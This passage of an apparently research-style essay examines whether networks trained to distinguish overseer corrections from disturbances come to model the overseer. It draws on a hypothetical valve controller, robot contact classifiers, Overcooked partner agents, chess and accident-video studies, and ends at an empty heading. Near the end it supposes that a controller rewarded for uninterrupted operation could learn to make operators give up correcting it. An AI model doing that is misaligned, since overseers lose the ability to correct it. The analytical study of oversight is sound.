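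The theorems also don't show that training will produce a robust agent. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had some treatment, and who must make good decisions there without first experimenting. The doctor must already know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. But if the training data leave causal relations undetermined, an agent can't learn them and so can't adapt. A classifier trained only on the old crew's pushes will probably fail with the new crew, as the duration rule did. So if a correction classifier contains no causal model, we should expect it to fail under some shift. High accuracy on the original 1,000 pushes doesn't show whether it contains a causal model.

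### Imitators

A new crew changes its habits without regard to the classifier, but a contractor who wants the lever out of the way has a reason to learn which pushes make it yield and copy them. Such imitation might seem to require a classifier to use information about the person pushing, not just surface cues.

Suppose the old crew still makes 180 long corrections in every 1,000 pushes, while the number of long disturbances rises from 80 as contractors learn to lean on the lever. Once that number passes 180, or 22.5% of disturbances, the controller should resist long pushes too, and duration no longer helps it decide. An investigator who finds this threshold can calculate that 90% of corrections are long. Coping with imitation therefore requires information about operators, but only about how their pushes look from outside, and a source cue is enough to carry it.

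If the engineer labels the imitations correctly and retrains the network, it will have to rely on some other difference, perhaps in how the force builds up. The contractors may then copy that as well. A badge would end this cycle, because contractors can't forge its signature. Without a badge, the contractors might eventually copy every detail of the force, and then no classifier could tell their pushes from the operators' by force readings alone.

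The controller could still use the circumstances of a push to tell corrections from imitations. Suppose the force traces of 180 corrections and 180 imitations are identical, but 90% of the corrections happen when the tank is nearly full, compared with 20% of the imitations. A controller that yields to these pushes only when the tank is nearly full misses 18 corrections and yields to 36 imitations, making 54 errors. A controller that ignored the tank would make 180. Once imitations occur, the controller can therefore reduce its errors by learning when operators tend to step in.

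Contractors can learn that too, and wait for the tank to fill. The classifier would then need to predict the operators in more detail than the contractors can. Imitators therefore do create pressure towards a predictive model of the overseer, but only if the training data includes correctly labelled imitations, the plant lacks a channel that is hard to forge, and the imitators know less than the classifier about what operators would do. If an imitator knows the operators as well as the classifier does and can copy everything the classifier senses, the classifier can't learn anything more that would help it tell them apart.

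Imitators also violate the condition that the agent's decision does not affect its environment, because their behaviour depends on which pushes the controller accepts. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove that robust agents must have learned a causal model even when their actions affect the environment. The algorithm in their workshop paper recovers most of this model from the agent's policies, but it must be given the probabilities of whatever the decision directly affects. At the valve, these would include how an operator or a contractor reacts when the lever resists. The algorithm therefore provides no evidence about whether the controller had to learn those reactions, which would be among the most useful parts of a predictive overseer model.

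Ceriscioli and Mohan also give conditions under which a single robust agent is enough to derive the best policies for all the other agents in its environment. At the plant, this would show what an operator with known goals ought to do, but a tired operator might do something else.

### One judgement or a long plan

A classifier only has to label the push. A controller that has to keep the tank within limits for a whole shift must also account for what people will do after it yields or resists. Richens, Abel and colleagues studied what such planning requires when the environment stays the same but the goals vary, in *General agents contain world models* (2025).

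Their agent can see the full state of its environment, which has finitely many states, all reachable from one another. It receives goals made up of steps to complete in order, and some goals offer a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error satisfies

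|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose that when the lever resists, the operator pushes harder 70% of the time. If the controller's failure rate is 0.1, the estimate of this probability is within about 0.10 of the true value for goals of depth 50, and within about 0.03 for depth 500. A controller this competent would encode how the operator reacts to resistance, which Ceriscioli and Mohan's algorithm takes as given.

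To recover the 70%, the investigator offers the agent a choice between two goals that both involve resisting the operator ten times. The agent achieves the first goal if the operator pushes harder at most r times, and the second if the operator does so more than r times. The agent's first action commits it to one goal. With a 70% chance each time, the second goal is the better choice up to r = 6, and the first is better from r = 7. The investigator estimates the probability from the value of r at which the agent switches, here seven out of ten, and more repetitions make the estimate more precise.

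The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an operator presses the emergency stop in 1% of cases, the error bound at depth 50 is about 0.02, so the controller could meet the standard while treating the emergency stop as if it never happened.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth these agents failed some goals completely, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The recovered model was still accurate on average if the agents' average regret was low, and its error shrank with depth at about the rate in the formula.

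Myopic agents, which pursue only goals to be reached in the next step, are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an optimal myopic agent need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. For a one-step goal, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to succeed. If the goal is for the operator to let go of the lever in the next step, a controller should yield whether yielding works 90% of the time and resisting 10%, or yielding works 60% of the time and resisting 50%.

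This exception may not cover a correction classifier, even though the classifier makes only one judgement about one push. Richens and Everitt's theorem also concerns single decisions, and its requirement for a causal model comes from changes in the environment, not from the length of a plan. A classifier that must cope with many different crews may therefore need a causal model even though it never plans. Neither planning nor a changing environment creates that need if the classifier only ever meets one crew in one plant.

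Richens and colleagues add that coping with changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose an alarm light always comes on at the same instant the operator grabs a lever. If the plant never changes, a controller can plan by representing only that the two happen together. If someone might disconnect the alarm, the controller must also represent whether the light causes the operator to grab the lever.

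*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the planning theorem to agents that see only part of the state and sometimes act at random. For agents that act at random, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two goals achieves at least half the best score and reveals nothing. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states and the agent must know the probabilities to choose between them. It may reach a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes also notes that moving at random is the best way to carry out these goals, because nothing penalises delay, and that the result might fail if speed mattered, as it does when a tank is overfilling.

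Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent does not need to know the underlying world. If a valve controller's reward depends on a flow meter, its goal is about readings, and the operator's intent is relevant only as far as it affects the meter. If the reward depends on leaving the valve where the operator wants it, the goal refers to a hidden state of a person, as does the engineer's label "correction".

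### Recovering a model from behaviour

In all these theorems, the investigator recovers the model from the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent. The post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* therefore calls "world model" a misleading name for the result. According to the post, a world model is a part of the agent that the agent uses when it reasons, and the theorem doesn't show that any such part exists. Richens and colleagues concede that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses the recovered model, for example to plan.

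A network's activations determine its choices, so any information we can infer from those choices must be somewhere in the network. But a linear probe may not find it, because it might be spread across many weights or appear only when an investigator combines the network's answers to thousands of questions.

Those questions are also hard to ask in practice, because an engineer can test a correction classifier with only a few crews and plant conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a world model guides the agent, and derive limits on how well the agent's past behaviour can predict its behaviour in new environments. So even if the engineer knew that the classifier contained a model of the operators, a few tests might not reveal how it would treat operators' pushes after the next change of crew.

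The controller from the start of this section shows how little a network may need to store. It can respond perfectly to every value of s by comparing it with 0.4. The investigator can deduce from this that one disturbance in ten is long, but the controller stores only the number 0.4 and no value that represents that fact.

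## Robots that classify pushes and robots that model the person pushing

The valve controller is hypothetical, but roboticists have built classifiers that do much the same job for robot arms that share a workspace with people. People sometimes take hold of the arm on purpose and sometimes walk into it. The arm should follow a deliberate push and move away from a collision. The classifiers judge only whether the contact was intended, and none of them checks whether the person is entitled to move the robot.

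### Telling a deliberate push from a collision

Golz, Osendorfer and Haddadin (2015), in *Using tactile sensation for learning contact knowledge*, used a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between classes of examples. They chose its input features based on physical models of contact and recordings of real impacts. They report high accuracy in simulation and on a real robot, which they attribute to the physics behind those features. Training only determined how to combine the features, so anything the classifier represents about intent is a combination of contact measurements that the researchers chose.

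*Intent Classification during Human-Robot Contact*, Fisher's University of Waterloo thesis, examines how many physical measurements a classifier needs to distinguish several kinds of intentional contact from accidental contact and from no contact. Support vector machines reached up to 87% accuracy, and very few features were enough for the best results. Convolutional networks, which detect local patterns in a signal, reached up to 93% with the help of simulated data. If a few physical measurements separate the classes this well, training on the labels does little to make a network represent anything more about the person.

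*A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction* (Lippi, Gillini and colleagues, 2021) uses recurrent networks to classify whether contact with a robot arm is deliberate. The seven-jointed arm wiped a table, moved bottles and held a mug for a person to fill. The system reduces each contact to a single number that varies over time before a network classifies it.

The system first estimates the residual torque, which is the effect of outside forces on the joints, from momentum, much as ADAPT does. Some of this torque comes from the task itself, such as the table pressing back against the sponge. The researchers recorded the task five times with nobody touching the arm and fitted a statistical model of the forces to expect at each moment. The system subtracts the expected torque and treats the remainder, τₕ, as coming from a person. One recurrent network tracks the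 size of τₕ to detect whether anyone is touching the arm.

When someone touches the arm, a depth camera tracks the person's skeleton to find the point of contact. The system can then work out the force h at that point from the relation τₕ = Jᵀh, where τₕ is the torque the contact produces at the joints and the matrix J describes how each joint moves the contact point. It passes only the magnitude of h to a recurrent network with 100 hidden units, which classifies the contact as intentional or accidental. That network can respond to how hard a push is, how fast it builds and how long it lasts, but it can't represent which way the person wants the arm to go.

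The network's training data came from about five minutes of one person touching the arm, half on purpose and half by accident. The person presumably staged the accidents, in which case every contact was deliberate and the network learned to distinguish two ways of touching an arm. Lippi and colleagues tested it on the same person and four new people, and scored it on each of the 50 readings per second.

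| Readings classified correctly | Person in the training data | Four new people |
|---|---|---|
| During intentional contact | 96.7% | 88.8% |
| During accidental contact | 76.7% | 65.7% |
| Overall | 89.3% | 81.6% |
| Overall, if the answer were always "intentional" | 63.3% | 68.9% |

The network beat the constant answer by 26 percentage points for the person it had trained on, but by only 13 for new people. It mistook about a third of the readings from new people's accidental contacts for deliberate ones. Some errors occur because the network needs several readings before it can judge a contact, but this delay affects the original person's scores too. The network had probably learned, in part, how one person pushes, just as the duration rule at the valve reflected one crew's habits. The test included only four new people, so it is hard to know how large the drop would be in general.

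The robot's response after classification doesn't depend on anything the network learned about the person. The system treats a deliberate push on the gripper as an attempt to correct the task, and the arm moves with the push. When the push ends, the arm resumes its original task, which is the behaviour that Losey and colleagues criticised. If a deliberate push is elsewhere on the arm, the joints shift while the gripper continues its task. After a collision, the arm retreats until the person is at a safe distance.

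### A "human" class without humans

*Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* shows how misleading the name of a class can be. In its experiments, a robot arm ran into objects, and a network classified each as human, PVC or aluminium from 200 milliseconds of torques and of errors in position and speed from the seven joints. In live tests the network was right 91.11% of the time, and it recognised all 30 contacts with a "human".

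A dummy arm stood in for the human, and nobody pushed the robot, so the data contained no intent to detect. PVC is more than 30 times as stiff as soft tissue, and aluminium is 20 times as stiff as PVC, so a network could do well by tracking how much the object gives way. According to the paper, older classifiers, which divided objects into soft and hard, could mistake a rubber workpiece for a person. But the dummy was the only soft object in the paper's own training data, so its network might well make the same mistake.

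The tests also reused the motions from training, with the objects in different places. All the missed PVC contacts came from two of the five motions, and the researchers think this may be a sign of overfitting. We can therefore infer little from 91% accuracy on familiar motions about how the classifier would do in a workshop, and even less about whether it has a feature for people.

### Adding a camera

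As with ADAPT, a force estimate alone can't distinguish a payload from a person's pull. Jaszczuk, Perdikaris and Figueroa (2026), in *Multimodal Interaction Estimation for Contact-Aware Adaptive Impedance Control*, try to tell them apart with a camera. Their classifier combines a quarter of a second of force readings with a cloud of 1,024 points that outlines the arm and whatever is near it. The controller compensates for the weight if the classifier detects a payload, and makes the arm compliant if it detects a human push.

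In about an hour of tests with three people, the classifier was right 91.89% of the time, compared with 80.66% for a method based on force thresholds. The improvement was greatest for vertical pushes, which closely resemble the force of a weight. With no load, accuracy for these pushes rose from 40% to 91%. The classifier was still right 96% of the time when people held their hands close to the arm without touching it, so it wasn't simply reacting to the sight of a hand.

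A view of someone's hand on the arm shows only that a person is the source of the push, not whether they are correcting the robot, stumbling against it or acting without permission. Much of the training data came from a simulated humanoid that pushed the arm at random points, with random strength and duration, so those pushes had no purpose for the network to learn. A version trained only on simulated data scored 38% on the real arm because it mistook unfamiliar sensor noise for pushes.

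Other recent robots treat contact as an instruction, but their designers decide in advance what it means. *Skin-Machine Interface with Multimodal Contact Motion Classifier* (2025) describes a classifier for a fixed set of touch gestures, each of which triggers a particular movement, with a separate "stop" class to prevent accidental operation. In *SixthSense* (2026), a humanoid stands up when someone pulls its arm, because a simple hand-written program links the pull to standing up.

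The scenario in *Feeling Through the Load* (2026) is closer to the valve. A four-legged robot carries a loose load across a factory floor. If the load slips, the robot should rebalance it and return to its path. If an operator pushes the load to steer the robot round a spilled liquid, the robot should yield and change its path. The robot doesn't know about the spill, but it can respond correctly by recognising only that someone is redirecting it.

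### Learning from the moments before a correction

A robot might also have to recognise when it needs a correction while nobody is there to give one. Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to do this in *When, Where, and What to Correct*. Their humanoid stacked trays, inserted a marker into a groove and stacked cups, using a policy that had learned from demonstrations and often failed at the last, most precise step. For each task, the researchers recorded eight to ten runs in which a person watched and adjusted the arm's motion with a handheld controller when necessary. They then trained the classifier, called a gate, which determines when to switch on a small learned adjustment to the original policy. Its inputs are features of the camera image, the arm's posture and the original policy's proposed action.

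A gate trained with the obvious positive examples, the moments when the person was correcting the arm, didn't fire in any of ten runs that the robot carried out alone. Singh and colleagues trained another on the five time steps before each correction, while the robot was still in control, and left out the corrections themselves. This gate fired in all ten runs.

Singh and colleagues' explanation is that a person correcting the arm has already moved it somewhere it wouldn't have gone by itself. A classifier can detect corrections from those positions, which don't occur when the robot is alone. A cue that predicts the label in training but isn't what the label is about is called a shortcut. The explanation fits the result well, although they didn't examine which features the failed gate had learned.

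The gate that worked predicts whether the overseer is about to begin a correction. On the marker task, it identified 17 of 36 corrections in runs it hadn't trained on. But it could do this without representing the person at all, by recognising situations in which the robot tends to fail, such as a marker slightly to one side of the groove. Singh and colleagues expect the gate to vary with the person who supplies the corrections, because people step in at different moments. So the gate may record one fact about its overseer, how much error that person tolerates, as a boundary between good and bad arm positions.

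With the gate in place, the researchers used reinforcement learning to find adjustments that completed the task, and average success rose from 33% to 75%. A policy that used the same gate but copied the person's adjustments succeeded in only 11 of 36 trials (31%). The corrections were therefore useful for their timing but not as examples to copy.

### Pushes that no known objective explains

Recognising a correction is enough for a robot that only has to yield. If it has to change its plan, it must also work out what the correction was for. Losey and colleagues' robot can do this only for features of the task that its designers listed, and the person may care about something that isn't on the list.

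Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, designed a robot that estimates whether it can explain a push at all. It uses a common model of human choice:

P(u | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β C(u, θ))

Here u is the push and θ is a set of weights on the known features. The cost C is high if the push leads to a motion that is bad according to those weights, or if it takes a lot of effort. The confidence parameter β says how closely the person's pushes should follow the model. If β is zero, every push is equally likely, and if it is very large, people almost always choose the push with the lowest cost. Earlier methods fixed β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it from each push:

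β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

In this formula, u* is the weakest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is the weight on effort. Confidence is high if the person wasted little effort.

Suppose the robot represents a cup's height above the table but not its tilt, and k/2λ is 1. One person pushes the cup down with a strength of 5, when 4.9 would have lowered it just as far. The squares of these strengths differ by about 1, so β is about 1. Another person uses the same strength to turn the cup upright and happens to lower it a little, though a push of strength 1 could have lowered it as much. The squares now differ by 24, so β falls to about 0.04.

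The robot converts β into a probability that the features on its list explain the push. The researchers calibrated this step on recorded pushes from people they had told what to correct. The higher this probability, the more the robot changes its weights. If the probability is close to zero, the robot keeps its old objective.

In a study with 12 people, Bobu and colleagues compared this robot with one that used a fixed β. When people corrected a feature that wasn't on the robot's list, the robot that estimated β ended up closer to the behaviour they were trying to teach. When the feature was on the list, the two did about equally well. Participants reported less unwanted learning from the robot that estimated β, but they didn't rate it significantly higher for understanding how they wanted the task done. Estimating β helped the robot detect pushes that its listed features couldn't explain,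 but didn't let it work out what the person meant by them.

The estimate fails if a feature on the list happens to vary with the one the person cares about. In another test, people guided the arm to keep a cup away from their bodies, a feature missing from the robot's list. Some of their paths also avoided a laptop, which was on the list. The robot inferred with high confidence from one of these paths that the person wanted to protect the laptop.

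Low confidence could also be a problem for oversight. An operator might close the valve because of a smell of gas that no sensor detects. The operator would have a good reason, but if it was not one of the reasons listed in the controller's model, a controller built like this robot would treat the correction as noise and learn little from it. β also does not separate corrections from disturbances, because the robot treats every outside force as coming from a person. If a trolley happened to press the arm straight down, the robot would treat the force as an efficient correction.

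### Predicting when people step in

Bobu and colleagues model what people want, but not why they push at one moment and not another. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model that decision too. They assume that a person steps in when their own action would be considerably better than what they expect the robot to do. For a given human action, the probability is

P(step in) = Φ(value of the human's action − value of the action expected from the robot − c)

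Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. Φ(0) is one half, and c is the effort of taking over. The full model averages over the actions the person might take.

One example is a robot that moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. Suppose the person could do something worth 5, but taking over reduces that value by 1. If the jar is glass and the person expects the robot to break it, the robot's action might be worth 2 to them. The probability that they step in is then Φ(5 − 1 − 2) = Φ(2), or about 98%. If the jar is plastic, the same movement might be worth 4, and the probability falls to Φ(5 − 1 − 4) = Φ(0), or 50%.

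People usually have to decide whether to step in before they see what the robot does next, so the formula depends on what they expect the robot to do. MILE has a separate network for these expectations, which Korkmaz and Bıyık call the mental model. The designers therefore deliberately built in a predictive model of the overseer that covers the overseer's beliefs about the robot. This model also lets the robot learn from moments when the person does nothing, because not stepping in suggests that the person expected the robot to do well enough.

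MILE reached 80% success at fitting an octagonal block through a hole with a real robot arm after four rounds of three runs each, while the other methods made little progress. MILE also did best or tied for best on four simulated tasks, but it had an advantage there because the simulated people intervened according to MILE's own formula. In a study with ten people, it predicted interventions better than both an ordinary neural network trained to classify them and a baseline that always predicted no intervention.

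After training, Korkmaz and Bıyık discard the mental model and use only the policy, so a robot can benefit from a model of its overseer without keeping it as a separate part. But they trained the policy and the mental model together, using the same errors in predicting when people would step in. The policy might have kept some information about the overseer, and Korkmaz and Bıyık don't report checking for it.

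MILE uses only the current situation, whereas people seem to respond to how things have been going. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise simulated robots on three tasks. The value of the robot's current action, relative to the best one available, was nearly the same whether or not people stepped in, but the preceding steps differed. People tended to take over after the robot had stopped making progress.

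Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore propose a simpler model, in which the chance that a person steps in depends on whether recent progress has fallen below a threshold. On held-out data, it predicted 61% of interventions, compared with 45% for a model based on how poor the current action was. Its predictions of an intervention were right 17.5% of the time, compared with 11% for the other model, so even the better model raises more than four false alarms for every correct one. The comparison didn't include MILE's own formula.

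About 30% of corrective takeovers left the robot further from completing its task. An engineer who labelled a push as a correction only if it helped with the task would therefore mislabel many real corrections.

The learning method in *Q-OIL* doesn't need to predict people. It records whether a person was in control at each step and gives the robot a bonus for the steps where one was, which encourages it to explore similar actions. Teegavarapu and colleagues use their model of people only to simulate supervisors in experiments. On a two-armed task, putting a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, the method succeeded in 50% of tests, while the strongest alternative never completed the task.

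The timing of a correction can also help a robot work out what the person wants. Suppose a robot is carrying a block towards a red hole. If red is correct, 10% of people would take hold of the arm at this point, and if blue is correct, 40% would. If the two holes were equally likely beforehand, a hand on the arm raises the probability that blue is correct to 80%, even before the person moves the arm.

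Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, applied this reasoning to 3,585 corrections from a study in which 120 people supervised a robot arm putting shapes into coloured holes. Their network receives seven measures of the robot's motion, such as whether it is heading straight for a given hole, and predicts when a person would step in if that hole were the goal. It predicted interventions better than a version given only a measure of the motion's efficiency, the usual basis for such models.

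Wang and colleagues inferred people's goals from the start of a correction, with and without timing. The version without timing used only where the person took hold of the gripper and which way they first moved it. Adding timing made the estimates more accurate for corrections in the first 90% of the robot's path, but less accurate when the very latest corrections were included. If the robot waited to see where the person let go, timing added nothing, because people usually released the gripper very close to the right hole. In this study, the model of the person was therefore useful only before the robot could measure the release point.

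### What the networks may have learned

A robot can yield to a push, or even learn from one, if it can detect that a person is pushing. It needs to know more about the person to infer their goal before they finish, or to apply the correction in situations where they haven't given one. In the systems that do predict people's choices, the designers deliberately modelled the person. Bobu and colleagues wrote down a model of how people choose their pushes, Korkmaz and Bıyık built a network to model people's expectations, and Wang and colleagues trained a network to predict when people would step in.

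This doesn't show that a plain contact classifier never develops such a model by itself. The experiments had few of the conditions that might produce one. Lippi and colleagues trained their classifier on a single person, and the dummy arm had no intentions. None of the tests included someone imitating an authorised operator, or labels that depended on what the person was about to do.

The researchers also judged these classifiers by their outputs. To see which inputs mattered, Fisher compared sets of features, and Wang and colleagues removed their seven measures of motion one at a time. Such comparisons show which measurements a network needs, but not what it computes from them. We can rule out a feature for the direction in which the person wants the arm to move in Lippi and colleagues' network, because the network never receives that direction. The camera-based classifier from Jaszczuk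 and colleagues receives much more information. Its point cloud can show a person's posture and reach, which might reveal that a push is coming, but the reported accuracies don't show whether the network represents this.

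## Experiments on whether networks come to model others unprompted

Unlike the roboticists, researchers have looked inside other networks for information that the networks were not trained to produce. They have studied agents that play a cooking game with partners of varying ability, a network trained on videos of people's accidents, and a network that predicts the orbits of planets. The orbit experiment addresses the more general question of whether a network that predicts well has learned the variables behind its data or only rules that suit its task, although planets have no intentions to model.

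### Partners of varying speed

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents on Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn a reward for each soup they deliver. The game has two tasks, putting ingredients in the pot and serving the soup. Each agent was a recurrent network with a memory of 128 numbers. Its partner consisted of two fixed, pre-trained networks, one for each task, and the agent could choose at every step which task the partner worked on.

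Partners differed in how long they had to wait between actions. The researchers drew a separate wait for each task, between one and nine timesteps during training, while the agent's own wait was always two. If a partner waits one step between actions on ingredients but nine when serving, the agent should leave the ingredients to the partner and serve the soup itself. The agent never received these numbers and wasn't rewarded for estimating them.

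The researchers compared three kinds of agent: those that trained with many partners and controlled their tasks, those that trained with many partners but had no such control, and those that trained with a single partner. They tested each kind with 46 partners in five kitchen layouts, using 20 random starts for each partner and layout. They then trained linear probes to read the partner's speed at each task from the agent's memory.

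At the start of an episode, the probes predicted a partner's speed from the agents' memories no better than probes trained on random numbers did. Their accuracy rose during the episode for all three kinds of agent. It was highest for agents that had trained with many partners and controlled their tasks, lower for agents that had trained with a single partner, and lowest for agents without control of their tasks. Mon-Williams and colleagues plot the accuracies but don't give numbers, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences.

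Training with a single partner gave agents no reason to tell partners apart, yet probes could still read something about a new partner's speed from their memories. This may be because a recurrent memory records what happens in the kitchen, and more happens when the partner is fast, so some information about a partner can be a by-product of remembering events. Only the probes' extra accuracy on agents with many partners and control suggests that training made those agents keep track of the partner.

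Even that extra accuracy may overstate what the agents stored. If an agent usually leaves ingredients to partners who are good at handling them, a probe could predict a partner's speed from the agent's memory of its own choice of task. The researchers also tested the probes on new episodes with the same 46 partners, not on unfamiliar ones. They kept only the best of five training runs in each layout, so the 20 random starts don't show how much the result would vary between trained agents.

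The agents' behaviour is better evidence that they used information about their partners. Agents that had trained with many partners more often gave each partner the task it was faster at. In another experiment, halfway through a 600-step episode, the researchers replaced a partner that was fast at ingredients with one that was fast at serving. The agent moved the new partner mostly to serving, and soup production recovered. The agent's memory also came to resemble its memory in episodes with a fast server throughout.

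Tracking a partner was worthwhile only if the agent needed help. When the researchers shortened the agent's wait between actions, it learned a policy that ignored its partner's abilities, and when they lengthened the wait, it struggled to learn the game.

Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained blind agents, which received only their own position, the direction they faced and what they were holding. The partner prepared ingredients but sometimes acted at random, and less competent partners did so more often. Blind agents that had trained with many partners averaged 9.43 soups per episode with six new partners. Agents that had trained with a single partner averaged 5.8, and a network without memory averaged 1.08. The researchers count this as partner modelling, but they report no probes of the blind agents' memories. Three of the six test partners acted at random at most 10% of the time,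 and the other three did so at least 90% of the time. Remembering a single bit, whether ingredients kept arriving in the pot, could be enough to tell the two groups apart.

### Influence and usefulness

Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that partner models emerge when agents can influence their partners. Another possible explanation is that an agent controlling its partner's task has to make a decision that depends on the partner's speed, so it has more use for that information than an agent without control. The theorems on memory fit this explanation, because they require a memory to separate two conditions only if those conditions require different actions.

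Chess records can be used to test whether a network models people when doing so helps it predict them but gives it no way to influence them. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict the next character in records of 16 million human games. The network saw only the moves, and its predictions couldn't affect the players. A linear probe on its activations still distinguished players with a skill rating below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The best probe on a network with random weights reached 69.3%.

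Karvonen also tested whether the network used this information by adding or subtracting the difference between its typical activations in high-skill and low-skill games. In games that began with 20 random moves, the unaltered network beat a standard chess program 16.7% of the time. Shifting the activations towards high skill raised its win rate to 43.2%, and shifting them towards low skill lowered it to 5.9%.

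A network can learn about people without being able to influence them. A chess player's skill affects which move comes next, so a network that predicts moves can use an estimate of skill throughout the game. A correction classifier also observes the overseer without influencing them, but it outputs one label per push, so it has less use for facts about them. It also has far less data to learn from, since the valve's records contain 1,000 labels, while the chess records contain billions of characters to predict.

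A network may not need to infer information about a person if it receives that information as an input. The chess network in *Playing Dumb* (2026), for example, is given the player's skill level. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such information in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Their agents trained against a mixture of other learning agents and simple opponents with random strategies. When the agents had to work out an opponent's strategy from its moves, they learned to adapt to it within a game and to cooperate with one another. They ended up defecting when the researchers told them at the start who the opponent was, or trained them against only one other learning agent. The researchers measured the agents' behaviour, not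 the contents of their memories, but the result suggests that a badge or login could make a controller less likely to learn to identify people by their behaviour.

Varied training partners and a memory don't always enable a network to adapt to new teammates. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on recordings of agents learning to cook with many teammates, in a version of Overcooked where each cook sees only part of the kitchen. With new teammates, the transformers often scored below random baselines and didn't improve as they gained experience. Changing how much history they received didn't close the gap. The test teammates followed hand-written rules, while those in training had learned their behaviour, so the transformers also faced a considerable distribution shift.

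A controller that moves the valve resembles the cook that assigns tasks more than the chess network. If some operators push harder when the lever resists and others give up, a controller rewarded for steady flow over a whole shift can use this difference to decide when to resist. The fast cook could ignore its partner because it could do the work alone, but a controller can't ignore an operator who can shut it down. Getting better at its task therefore probably wouldn't remove the controller's reason to model the operator.

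Weis and colleagues also froze an agent that had learned to adjust to its opponents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, steering it into cooperating on unfair terms and taking a larger share of the reward. Operators adapt too, and may stop trying to correct a valve whose lever always resists. A controller rewarded for uninterrupted operation could learn to make them give up. The analogy is loose, because the new agent's training method included a built-in model that predicted how the game would continue, which a valve controller might lack.

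### Goals in videos of accidents

The experiment closest to training on labels for corrections and disturbances uses amateur videos. Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019), in *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*, collected 20,338 clips from online compilations of people failing at things, such as someone who tries to jump off a raft and trips into the sea. For about 14,000 clips, paid workers marked the moment the action started to become unintentional. Three workers marked each clip, and their answers typically varied by about half a second.

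The amount of movement in a clip partly predicts these labels. Epstein and colleagues trained networks to classify short video clips as intentional, unintentional or transitional. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. A network given only the amount of movement was right 44.0% of the time, and one that learned from the video itself was right 59.4% of the time.

In *Learning Goals from Failure*, Epstein and Vondrick (2020) asked whether training on these labels also produces features that reveal people's goals. They trained a network from scratch to predict whether each clip came before, during or after the marked moment, and to detect when they had swapped two parts of a video or inserted a piece of another. The second task required no human labels, and neither training signal described people's goals. The trained network sorted clips into the three classes with 77.9% accuracy, helped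 by a transformer that related each clip to the rest of the video.

The researchers then froze the network and trained a linear decoder on its features, this time using labels for goals. Workers had written down what the person in each video was trying to do and what went wrong, and software reduced their answers to a subject, a verb and an object, such as "athlete wins game". The decoder had to predict the goal from clips before the failure, and what went wrong from clips after it. The table gives the percentage of first guesses that were correct for each of four sets of features.

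| Features | Average per word | All three words |
|---|---|---|
| Epstein and Vondrick's network | 36.3% | 3.3% |
| Earlier network trained on the same marked moments, one short clip at a time | 33.5% | 2.9% |
| Network trained to name actions in other videos | 30.0% | 2.1% |
| Random features | 30.4% | 1.4% |

Random features do surprisingly well, probably because the decoder can guess common words. For objects, Epstein and Vondrick's network was right 45.0% of the time and random features 44.8%. The network's largest advantage was for subjects, at 34.3% against 23.7%, but the subject identifies who is acting, not what they want. The verb is a better test of whether the features reveal a goal, and there the network scored 29.7% against 22.7%. All these scores combine goals with descriptions of what went wrong. When the decoder had five guesses per word, the network trained to name actions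 did slightly better on average, with 63.2% against 62.3%.

Epstein and Vondrick also altered the features of accidental clips until the network classified them as intentional, then ran the same decoder again. The correct goal appeared among the decoder's first five guesses 1.6 percentage points more often, and the correct failure 3.3 points less often. The same procedure changed the results for the other two trained networks by at most 0.4 points. This suggests a weak link between the network's feature for intent and its information about goals.

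They also found individual units whose activations correlated with particular words, and interpreted these units as detectors of common intentions. But 512 units and 3,615 words make about 1.85 million possible pairs, so the few strongest correlations could look impressive even if the network had no such detectors. Duka, Kukleva and Schiele (2022) continued the work on recognising unintentional action, and *SPIKE-RL* (2025) cites their paper alongside the original videos.

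Training on intent therefore made goals somewhat easier to decode, but the videos already contained a lot of information about goals. A person standing at the edge of a raft is probably about to jump, and a network can learn to recognise rafts without modelling anyone's plans. The force readings at the valve contain much less information about the operator's surroundings, so a classifier trained on them has fewer cues of this kind to the operator's goals.

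### Accurate orbits and a false law of gravity

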